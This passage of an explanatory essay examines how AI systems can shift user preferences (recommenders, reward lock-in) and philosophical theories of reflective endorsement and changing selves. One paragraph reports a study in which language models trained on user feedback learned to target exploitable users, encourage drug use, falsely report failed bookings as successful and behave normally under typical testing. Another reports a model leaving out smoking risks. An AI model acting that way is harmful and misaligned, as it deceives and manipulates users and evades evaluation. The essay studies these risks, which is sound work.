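Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out despising conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the developer learns his preferences, the system scores best by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. If he later began to doubt them, the system would try to convert him back, because it would still score its actions by his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In their example, a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought may encourage those patterns, even though the user would otherwise have come to question them.

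Asking people again from time to time what they want may not stop the system from reinforcing their earlier preferences. Someone who believes in conspiracy theories and has seen nothing else since the last survey will probably ask for more of them, and the developer will take this as confirmation that the system had their preferences right.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that something similar could happen to whole populations. Language models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write. The paper uses a mathematical model to argue that this loop could make opinions less diverse and entrench false beliefs. It also reports real-world evidence that the loop reinforces users' beliefs, but the claim that people converge on false ones remains a hypothesis.

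A system that optimizes initial reward can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original preferences, but it is −5 by his new ones, because he is worried and still missing his target. In an example with the same structure, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man achieves his ambition to be a poet and finds that he dislikes the life.

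### Longer and shorter horizons

Converting Bob gives a higher total score only over three or more steps, so a developer might shorten the system's horizon to prevent it, but a short horizon can also favor clickbait. Suppose a user who trusts a feed gives a news story a 5 and a clickbait story an 8. After one clickbait story, the user loses trust and gives everything afterwards a 1. A system that considers only the next step chooses clickbait first. Over five steps, this scores 8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, while news alone would have scored 25. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

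Even the long-sighted system can raise its score by serving clickbait at the end. Four news stories followed by one clickbait story score 28, because the loss of trust comes after the period the system scores.

A longer horizon therefore makes slower forms of influence possible and gives them more time to pay off, but it also makes the system count delayed costs. With the numbers used here, a system that always looked two steps ahead would happen to leave Bob alone and keep serving news. But a real recommender can influence people in many ways, which pay off or do damage at different speeds, and no single horizon is likely to suit all of them.

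### When every possible self must agree

ParetoUD is named after its two requirements, *Pareto efficiency* and *unambiguous desirability*. A behaviour is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about scores it at least as highly as inaction. Among these behaviours, the system must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other would score higher with one version of the person without scoring lower with another.

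Bob as he is now scores each push 110 points below being left alone, so a single push breaks the rule. The rule works well for Bob, but it gives every version of a person the same veto. One version of a smoker who wants to quit may resent any interference with cigarettes, and that version could block help the smoker wants today. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing that all the versions accept, its developers should ask whether to build it.

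A unanimity rule can also allow a questionable method. In Charlie's case, ParetoUD permits the assistant to make him anxious, because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units of water than one. Each version compares the two amounts with his own level of anxiety held fixed, so the comparison leaves out the anxiety that the assistant causes.

### Simulated users

These examples show what an objective would reward, but not whether training produces such behaviour. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated users. The users adapted their tastes to what they expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged.

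The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained to maximise engagement over a longer period. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommender stood in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
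|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got more engagement by moving users towards the tastes that were easiest to serve. The users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less strongly.

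The recommender in the last row also earned reward for serving users' initial preferences and those they would have developed under random recommendations. It scored far better on both than the ordinary long-term version, but engagement was about 30% lower.

The researchers designed this environment to reward changing people's tastes, and they note that not all real settings do. They also tested whether a developer could use a model learned from users' past choices to predict the changes before releasing a recommender. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated how well the worst one, the long-term recommender, would score by users' initial preferences. Its estimate was 1.28, and the true score was −0.08.

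An early experiment found that training can also teach chatbots to single out the people who are easiest to exploit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users. The models learned to encourage drug use in users who would reward them for it, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, the models learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved normally with everyone else, so a test on typical users would have missed the problem. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

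Most of these models exploited the simulated users' existing weaknesses rather than changing what the users wanted. In one scenario that came closer to doing so, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The models learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

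### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments with real people have tested separate parts of the loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) shows that a recommender can prolong a temporary change in behaviour. A platform's campaign to promote a social good changed what people did, and the recommender learned from this and rearranged their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which the study attributes to the recommender's learning and not just to persuasion or novelty. This could happen even if people's underlying tastes had not changed.

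Whether feeds change what people think is more disputed. The largest tests concern politics, and they measure opinions and feelings instead of tastes in content. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

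Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views. The algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues think this partly explains the result, because those activists' posts would also appear in a chronological feed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

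A list of followed accounts may be an unreliable record of what a person really wants, because the algorithm may have suggested some of those accounts. This complicates the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, which compared the platform's ranking with recent posts from followed accounts.

The difference between switching on and switching off has another possible explanation. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select themselves. These users may respond differently to new content, although adjusting for their age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't change the result.

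Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on *affective polarisation*, the gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram also found no effect on political attitudes from replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed, limiting resharing or showing less from like-minded sources. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that removing an algorithm may be a poor test of how it affected people when they first used it.

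Some experiments that changed the ranking itself did affect polarisation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer.

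*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months, a browser extension applied one of five rankings designed to promote constructive or informative posts. On average, these rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The extension didn't work in phone apps, so participants may have seen a lot of unaltered content.

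*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which video recommendations caused no substantial change in attitudes. The researchers built a website resembling YouTube and tested it with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some saw a balanced set of four recommendations, while others saw three that agreed with the video and one that opposed it. The slanted recommendations did change what people watched. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the result is evidence against rapid mass radicalisation, but it doesn't rule out slow change over months.

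These findings make it hard to claim that feeds generally transform people's politics. The measurable effects are small, and many experiments found none. But small effects could still matter when a system learns from millions of people for years, especially if they alter whom people follow and therefore what they see next. None of the field experiments shows that training favoured a change in attitudes because the change increased engagement. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative posts simply because they attracted more clicks, and shifted opinions as a side effect.

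### Teaching and therapy also change people

Changing people's preferences is not wrong in itself, and teachers and therapists often do it. A good literature course leaves students wanting to read books that once bored them. People often go to therapy because they want to stop wanting something. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems that may be valuable mainly because they influence their users.

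They also describe an AI personal trainer for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want the trainer to nudge her into exercising, so she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is up and moving, she scores further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. She would then want nudges even on days when she is tired.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might approve of nudging Diana. No formula that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can give both answers, so the difference must depend on something the numbers don't include. Diana's case isn't entirely clear either, since she may be ill or entitled to an evening on the couch.

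In their study of changes in people's moral judgments, Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, which an AI system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. They argue that users will lose trust in a system that misses legitimate changes. Telling the two apart requires evidence about how the change happened. For example, a student chose the course and can argue with the teacher, while a recommender may change a viewer's tastes without the viewer or the developer noticing.

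A designer can't avoid the issue by leaving preference change out of the model, because the system will influence people anyway. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes in themselves as well as the system's individual actions. Diana could then say that she dislikes nudges but welcomes becoming someone who exercises, and Bob could object to being converted however much he would enjoy it afterwards. Once converted, though, Bob would object just as strongly to being converted back.

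## Reflective endorsement as the test of what a person values

In a calm moment, Diana would probably say she'd be glad to become someone who exercises, while Bob would probably be appalled at the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. This suggests that AI systems should follow the wants a person would endorse on reflection and discount the others. Philosophers have worked out several versions of this rule, but they disagree about what reflection involves and why a person's reflective judgment should outrank a craving.

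### Four versions of the test

Harry Frankfurt proposed one version of this test in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a burger. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt is most concerned with the *second-order volition*, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to take it. The doctor has a second-order desire to feel the craving but no second-order volition to act on it.

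Frankfurt compares two addicts who both want the drug, both want to refrain, and both give in. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to refrain, and sees the craving as an outside force. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which desire he acts on. A momentary want fails Frankfurt's test if someone acts on it while wanting to act on a different desire. Alice's request for fast food fails if she wants both to eat the burger and to keep to her diet, and wants to act on the second desire. If she has no view about which desire to act on, her request neither passes nor fails. People probably have no such view about much of what they watch and click on.

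Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) tests desires against information instead. Brandt counts a desire as rational only if it would survive the person repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind, a procedure he calls *cognitive psychotherapy*. A momentary want therefore fails if it depends on ignorance, or on not thinking about something the person knows. Alice's craving might disappear if she pictured her last blood test whenever it arose. But a smoker may have watched a parent die of lung cancer and still want a cigarette, so a craving that fails Frankfurt's test can pass Brandt's.

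In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed self, free of errors in reasoning, would want them to want in their actual situation. A fully informed Alice would not want to see a doctor, since she would already know what the doctor would say, but she would want the actual Alice to go. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. An informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, so the craving for milk doesn't count toward his good.

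Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To decide, they consider whether they could act on it and still be the person they value being, such as a good parent, a loyal friend or an honest colleague. Korsgaard calls these self-descriptions *practical identities*. A momentary want fails this test if acting on it would betray an identity the person is committed to. The wish to send an angry message to a friend could fail even if the sender knows all the facts and would still be angry however long they thought about them.

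One difficulty with this test is that people can value terrible identities. G. A. Cohen, in a commentary in the same book, gives the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard replies that someone who kept reflecting would find that all their particular identities depend on valuing themselves as a human being, which commits them to valuing other people too. Many philosophers doubt this last step. Without it, the test can show which wants fit the life a person has chosen, but not whether that life is good.

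### Why a higher-order desire should win

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asks why a higher-level desire should have any special authority. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds one more desire to the conflict, and the person may be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to the craving. Alice may want her diet to win and also wish she cared less about diets. It isn't obvious that this third desire should settle the matter, or that a fourth couldn't overturn it.

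Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that a person can make a decisive commitment, after which no further question remains about whether they want to want what they want. Watson finds this arbitrary, because the person has simply stopped asking. If the commitment is what matters, a person could commit directly to a course of action, and the hierarchy of desires would be unnecessary. In later essays, Frankfurt described identification as being satisfied with a desire, in the sense of having no interest in changing it. This ends the regress without adding another desire. But someone may be satisfied with a desire only because they are tired, or because a year of exposure to a recommender system has made them satisfied with it.

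Watson distinguishes between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit the opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing any value in doing so. In other cases, a person sees some value in what they want but wants it more than that value warrants. Watson identifies people's values with the aims and principles they would defend when calm and not deceiving themselves. People usually apply these values directly to courses of action, asking what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they want to act on.

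Two of Watson's observations make the test harder for an assistant to use. First, some desires temporarily change what a person judges to be good. At eight in the evening, Alice may sincerely say that the burger is worth it, although she would have denied this at noon and will deny it tomorrow. An assistant that asks "Do you endorse this?" when she orders will get an answer influenced by the craving. Second, long-standing guilt, like an appetite, may not reflect a person's values. Someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may feel guilty about leaving a marriage they see no reason to continue. Alice's guilt after a burger is therefore weak evidence that she values the diet.

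Watson also thinks appetites can contribute to what a person values. People value meals partly because they get hungry, and if tasteless capsules replaced food and ended hunger, most of us would think we had lost something. Someone's considered view of a good life can include acting on many momentary wants.

None of these accounts deals well with preferences that someone else has produced. Watson points out that the conditioned citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires, and admits that the same problem affects *Free Agency*. Bob the believer would also pass these tests. He wants to see conspiracy theories, wants that desire to guide him, and would defend it when calm. To reject his endorsement, a system needs information about how he came to have it.

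### Whether one informed self can judge every life

Full-information accounts can handle Bob's case, because a version of him who knew the facts would see that the theories were false. But they may require the informed self to do more than a human being can. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. Knowing what it would be like to live as a monk or a soldier seems to require having that experience, and some experiences rule out others. For example, part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community is not knowing what other communities offer. Someone who had already lived in a city couldn't experience Amish life as an insider does. If they first forgot the city, they would later have to remember both lives to compare them, and it isn't clear that they could compare them fairly.

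Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that whoever makes the comparison must have some temperament. A timid person can't fully appreciate an adventurer's life, and a version of them who could would no longer be timid. The more a person has to change to judge every life, the less reason the original person has to accept the judgment. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* starts from a similar intuition, that the standards for judging someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to that person's own ends.

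In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objects that a fact's effect on desire may depend on how vividly it is presented, for example as a statistic, a photograph or a story. A photograph of a diseased artery might end Alice's craving when a table of risks would not, but a close-up of someone chewing might also put her off salad. Brandt's procedure therefore needs a correct way of presenting the facts, which the facts alone don't determine.

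Railton's advice model answers part of this. The informed self only has to say what would be good for someone with the actual person's temperament and limits, and doesn't have to want that person's life. A timid person's adviser can recommend a quiet life without being timid. But the adviser still has to understand that life well enough to compare it with other lives.

A more modest reply is that most decisions don't require anyone to survey every possible life. Lonnie's choice of drink depends on one fact about his stomach. To advise Alice about dinner, an assistant would need to know about her health, her plans and how she tends to feel afterwards, which is a lot but not impossible. Sobel's objection is much stronger against a system that claims to know the best career or religion for someone. This is a problem for designers, because acting on a passing mood also does the most damage in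 large decisions.

### When the order of reflection matters

Reflection may also lead the same person to different conclusions depending on what they think about first. Suppose someone rates the idea of moving abroad on a scale from −10 to +10 and starts at 0. Thinking about adventure moves the rating halfway from its current value to +10, and thinking about the friends they would leave behind moves it halfway to −10. If they think about adventure first, the rating goes to +5 and ends at −2.5. If they think about their friends first, it goes to −5 and ends at +2.5.

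Thinking for longer doesn't help in this example. If the person keeps alternating between the two thoughts, the rating ends up swinging between about +3.3 and −3.3, and the conclusion depends on which thought came last. They could avoid this by giving both thoughts equal weight, which would leave the rating at 0 in either order. But the first thought can also affect what they think about next. Someone who thinks of adventure first may read travel books and talk to happy emigrants, while someone who thinks of friends first may spend the summer with them and never read the books.

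One reply is to accept the disagreement. If some careful, well-informed versions of a person would move and others would stay, perhaps neither choice is better for that person. The test of reflection still rules out options that every version would reject. A momentary preference can reasonably decide among the rest, since it isn't overriding anything the person values. This also limits what an assistant can claim. If it happens to raise adventure first when helping someone think through a decision, the considered preference they report may partly result from that choice of topic.

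### Huckleberry Finn's better impulse

The accounts so far differ about what reflection is but agree that it should correct impulse. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that impulse is sometimes right and reflection wrong. The best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up believing that Jim is someone's property and that helping him is theft. After thinking it over, he decides to turn Jim in and sets off by canoe to do it. But when two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck says he is white, and then despises himself for his weakness.

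By Frankfurt's test, Huck's impulse to protect Jim shouldn't count, because Huck wants his conscience to win. The impulse also conflicts with the principles he would defend when calm. Yet almost every reader thinks Huck did the right thing. Jonathan Bennett, who brought the case into philosophy in 1974, treated it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Arpaly goes further and argues that Huck is responding to good reasons that he leaves out of his considered judgment, rather than acting on blind feeling. During their journey he has seen Jim's hopes, fears and kindness, and has come to respond to him as a person without ever putting that conclusion into words.

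A defender of full information can reply that Huck reflected badly. He had absorbed falsehoods about black people without examining them, and a better-informed Huck would have endorsed the impulse. This is a good defense of Brandt and Railton, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that people's actual reflection is reliable. An assistant that asked Huck for his considered preference, waited a day and asked again would have helped him betray Jim.

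The example concerns what is right, and an impulse could be morally better without expressing what the person values. Another of Arpaly's cases is closer to everyday advice. Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry, but once on the course she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. She is responding to facts about the course, such as that the research doesn't use her talents and that the students who enjoy it are very different from her. She hasn't worked out that these are reasons to leave, and still thinks she should stay. If she leaves on an impulse, she acts against her best judgment, but Arpaly thinks this may be more rational than staying.

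Emily's restlessness and Alice's craving are both momentary wants that conflict with a plan, but they respond to different things. The craving comes when Alice is hungry and goes when she has eaten, so it is little evidence of whether the diet is a good idea. The restlessness returns in different settings and moods, and gets worse when Emily does the work itself. If Alice were miserable at most meals for three months, her feelings would start to look like Emily's, and the assistant would have reason to ask whether the diet was wrong for her. A system that treats every departure from a plan as weakness of will ignores this evidence.

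### Whether purified preferences exist

Economists use a version of reflective endorsement to try to work out what people would choose without their biases. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs the preferences the person would have shown with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, when psychologists have found no such agent.

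One of their examples is an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is mistaken.

They also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with *SuperReasoner*, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But he has no formula for weighing health against enjoyment, and neither economics nor logic provides one. If his reasons leave the choice open, he breaks no rule by taking whatever is at the front, as Joe does. So there may be no hidden preference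 to find even after all Joe's errors are removed.

Hausman replied that we can tell what Joe prefers without assuming an inner agent. On his view, if Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers fruit. *On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) responds with a Joe who also cares about small pleasures and spontaneity. This Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. An observer who treats Joe's view at the mirror as his clearer judgment is assuming the point in dispute. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on which situation he is in.

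*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) defends policies that steer people's choices without restricting them, such as reminders and default options. Sunstein argues that many cases are easy. A patient who forgets his heart medication is glad of a text message, and a smoker who wishes he could quit is glad of anything that helps. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, 70% agreed that they did. The survey was informal, and admitting to some problem doesn't mean accepting help with a particular one, but the result suggests that many people see some of their own wants as lapses.

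Sunstein concedes that other cases are harder. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If it had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that instead. Since she would endorse either plan, the employer can't use her endorsement to choose the default. Sunstein thinks the employer then has to ask directly which plan would improve her life, or look at what informed people pick when they choose actively. The employer can still use endorsement to rule out plans she would dislike afterwards. An assistant's default settings raise the same problem, since users may be satisfied only because they have got used to what they were given.

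Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, instead gives up the idea that people have "true preferences." On this view, people may combine the many things they care about only when they have to choose. Bernheim therefore counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. For example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers that it contains bananas, but it contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. An economist can correct this mistake without judging which fruit she ought to like.

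Bernheim does not try to resolve the remaining inconsistencies. His method treats one option as clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, the economist concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. This avoids claiming more than the person's choices support, but it is not very helpful in Alice's case. She knows what is in a burger and what it does to her, so neither her instruction nor her request rests on a factual error, and neither overrides the other.

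In a 2021 response to critics, Sugden accepts that this tolerance of ambiguity doesn't require an inner rational agent, but argues that Bernheim assumes one when he decides which choices count as mistakes. In an experiment that Bernheim helped to run, people valued the same investment differently when they saw its final payout and when they saw its rate of return. If a person didn't understand compound interest, the researchers trusted the valuation based on the final payout. Sugden objects that both figures describe the investment correctly, and that an untrained person may have no settled attitude to waiting for money that one description could reveal better than the other.

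Thoma (2021) defends Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's approach and suggests thinking of purified preferences as those a person would reach by reasoning well from their current interests, without changing those interests. Sugden answers that people's sense of what matters to them may shift with momentary cues as much as their choice of snack does.

Sugden's side is persuasive against any system that claims to have found a complete ranking of everything a person wants, but less persuasive against narrower corrections. Even Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are making a mistake. An assistant can also check how far a person's judgments depend on context. Joe defends the cake when he is in the cafeteria and the fruit when he is at the mirror, so he has no settled view for an assistant to enforce. A smoker who wants to quit whether he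 is eating breakfast, working or even lighting a cigarette does have a settled view, and an assistant can notice it without a theory of an inner agent.

### Three proposals for AI systems

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, extends these ideas to humanity as a whole. It proposes that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In an example similar to Norma's, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful AI that knew this would give him box B.

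Yudkowsky anticipated some of the difficulties with reflection. The AI would extrapolate people's wishes and estimate how unpredictable the result was, how much the wishes contradicted each other, and how hard the result would be to explain to people as they are now. It would act only where the extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would need stronger agreement to do something people didn't understand than to stop them doing something they would regret. This is a reasonable response to the problem of order, because the AI would do nothing if different paths of reflection led to different conclusions. But someone still has to decide which paths to include and how much agreement is enough.

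Some philosophers ask why anyone should idealise desires. More information would be an advantage if reflection helped people discover what was good independently of their desires, but if desires make things good, it is less clear why the desires of an imaginary, better-informed person should count for more than real ones. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's paper, mentions this objection but leaves open whether it applies to Yudkowsky's proposal. The objection has little force in Fred's case, because he would correct his own request as soon as he saw inside the boxes.

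Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, prefers a nearer target, which he calls *short-term preferences-on-reflection*. "Short-term" means the preferences are about what the assistant should do now or soon. "On reflection" means they are what the user would say after thinking it over, not their first reaction. An assistant managing someone's savings would need to know that, if they thought about it, they would want it to warn them of risks, keep them informed and let them correct its mistakes. It wouldn't have to work out their ideal life. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argues that an AI that follows such preferences will tend to stay under its user's control, because users want that control.

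This avoids most of Sobel's objection, since nobody has to compare whole lives. It also keeps the result close enough to the actual person that they could check it. But a short period of reflection may leave deep errors in place. Huck had thought about what to do next and concluded that he should report Jim. Christiano would answer that people who remain in control can go on learning and change their minds later, but a later change of mind would have come too late to help Jim.

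In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target, even when the person has reflected on them. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values can't be traded against each other on a single scale, so it is unclear what it means to satisfy preferences that change or conflict between settings. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, which would be the standards of the job for a system with a narrow job and those of a good assistant for a general assistant.

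Human professionals already work like this to some extent. A good accountant tells a client about a tax risk whether or not the client is in the mood to hear it, and doesn't need a theory of the client's true self. Professional standards are also public, so people can criticise them, whereas it is hard to criticise a system's private estimate of what Alice would want if she were wiser. But a good assistant pays attention to what its user wants, so its standards must cover cases in which the user wants two incompatible things.

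Roles can also have bad standards. In Huck's society, a respectable person was supposed to return people who had escaped from slavery. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reject that standard because they require all relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the rules, and Jim would never have agreed to it.

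## Whose preferences count when a person changes: the earlier self or the later one

People can also think carefully at two different times and reach different conclusions. Someone may decide at 20, with good information and a clear head, to devote their life to music, and decide just as carefully at 30 that physics is more worthwhile. Both preferences come from careful thought, so asking whether each one holds up on reflection doesn't settle which one counts. Philosophers disagree about whether the old preference gives the person any reason to act on it now, and about how much someone choosing today should care what they will want later.

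### Desires that a person has outlived

Only some desires stop mattering once they have gone. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the example of wanting to swim when the moon rises, which most people would want only if they still felt like swimming by then. Such a desire is *conditional on its own persistence*. Parfit also describes a desire without this condition. He imagines meeting a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed in life. He knows the feeling will soon fade, but he wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares by then.

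Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet. This desire was also unconditional, since he wanted to be a poet even if other careers came to attract him more. He later lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. Most people would say he has no strong reason to write poems now.

This answer is a problem for the theory that a rational person tries to satisfy all the desires of their whole life, whatever their dates. The theory implies that Parfit should write poems, because he wanted to so strongly and for so long. Its defenders can avoid this by excluding past desires, but then they admit that the date of a desire matters, and they need a new explanation of why future desires should count as much as present ones. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's argument that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about.

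Giving future desires equal weight seems least plausible when they rest on values. In an example Parfit borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man loves risk and spontaneity but expects to care about security, wealth and status in twenty years. If all his desires counted equally, he might have to avoid signing a petition now because it could embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks the young man should give priority to his present values. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because someone who believes a particular future opinion will be better justified has in effect already adopted it.

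Childhood wishes are easy to dismiss for several reasons. A boy who wants to drive trains probably assumes that he will enjoy it, knows little about the job, and has made no promises to anyone. The wish in Parfit's Venice example is harder to dismiss. For fifty years, someone works to save the city and pays into a preservation fund, wanting Venice to survive even if they stop caring about it. If a new passion then replaces this one, cancelling the payments would arguably betray something, even though the desire to save Venice is gone, just like the boy's wish to drive trains.

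One explanation is that commitments create something a later self can complete or ruin. The Venice donor has fifty years of work at stake, and someone who has made a promise has another person relying on it. A promise to look after a friend's children still holds after the friendship cools. But the reason to keep it comes from the friend and the children, so the example doesn't show that a past desire counts in its own right.

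### The young Russian

Parfit's best-known case combines a change of values with a promise. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

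Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. A smoker who begs for cigarettes may be an exception, because craving clouds judgment, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit argues that the Russian's wife can still regard herself as bound if she thinks she made the promise to someone else, the young man she married. Parfit holds that a person's survival consists in connections of memory, character and intention. When these weaken enough over time, we can naturally speak of an earlier and a later self.

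But this way of speaking also helps the husband, because if he is too different from the young man to release his wife from her promise, he can complain that somebody else gave away his land. Parfit recognises part of the difficulty, since he says the idea that people can commit their later selves is open to objection.

Readers may also sympathize with the young man largely because they approve of his cause. Suppose instead that a young aristocrat makes his wife promise never to let him give his land away, and he becomes a socialist at 50. Few people would want her to hold him to his earlier ideals, though he too asked for the promise when young and changed his mind later. The original case therefore gives little support to the idea that earlier selves have authority because they came first.

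### Binding oneself in advance

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster examined how people bind themselves by acting now to make a choice harder to reverse later, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Before he hears the Sirens, Ulysses wants to sail past them, and he will be glad afterwards that he did. He disagrees only while he hears the song. The Russian's new values, by contrast, may last for the rest of his life, so there may be no later time when he is glad he bound himself.

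In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster warned that apparent self-binding in politics is often an attempt to bind other people. A constitution, for example, mostly restricts later generations. A young person who restricts a permanently changed older self is in a similar position to the constitution's framers, because the older self no longer shares the reasons for the restriction.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a more drastic arrangement in a 1984 lecture on self-command. Patients at a clinic in Denver who wanted to stop using cocaine could write a letter confessing their addiction and leave it with the staff. If a patient tested positive in a random test, the clinic would post the letter. A doctor might address his to the state medical board and ask it to revoke his licence. The letter makes the consequences of a lapse so severe that the patient's future self will probably resist.

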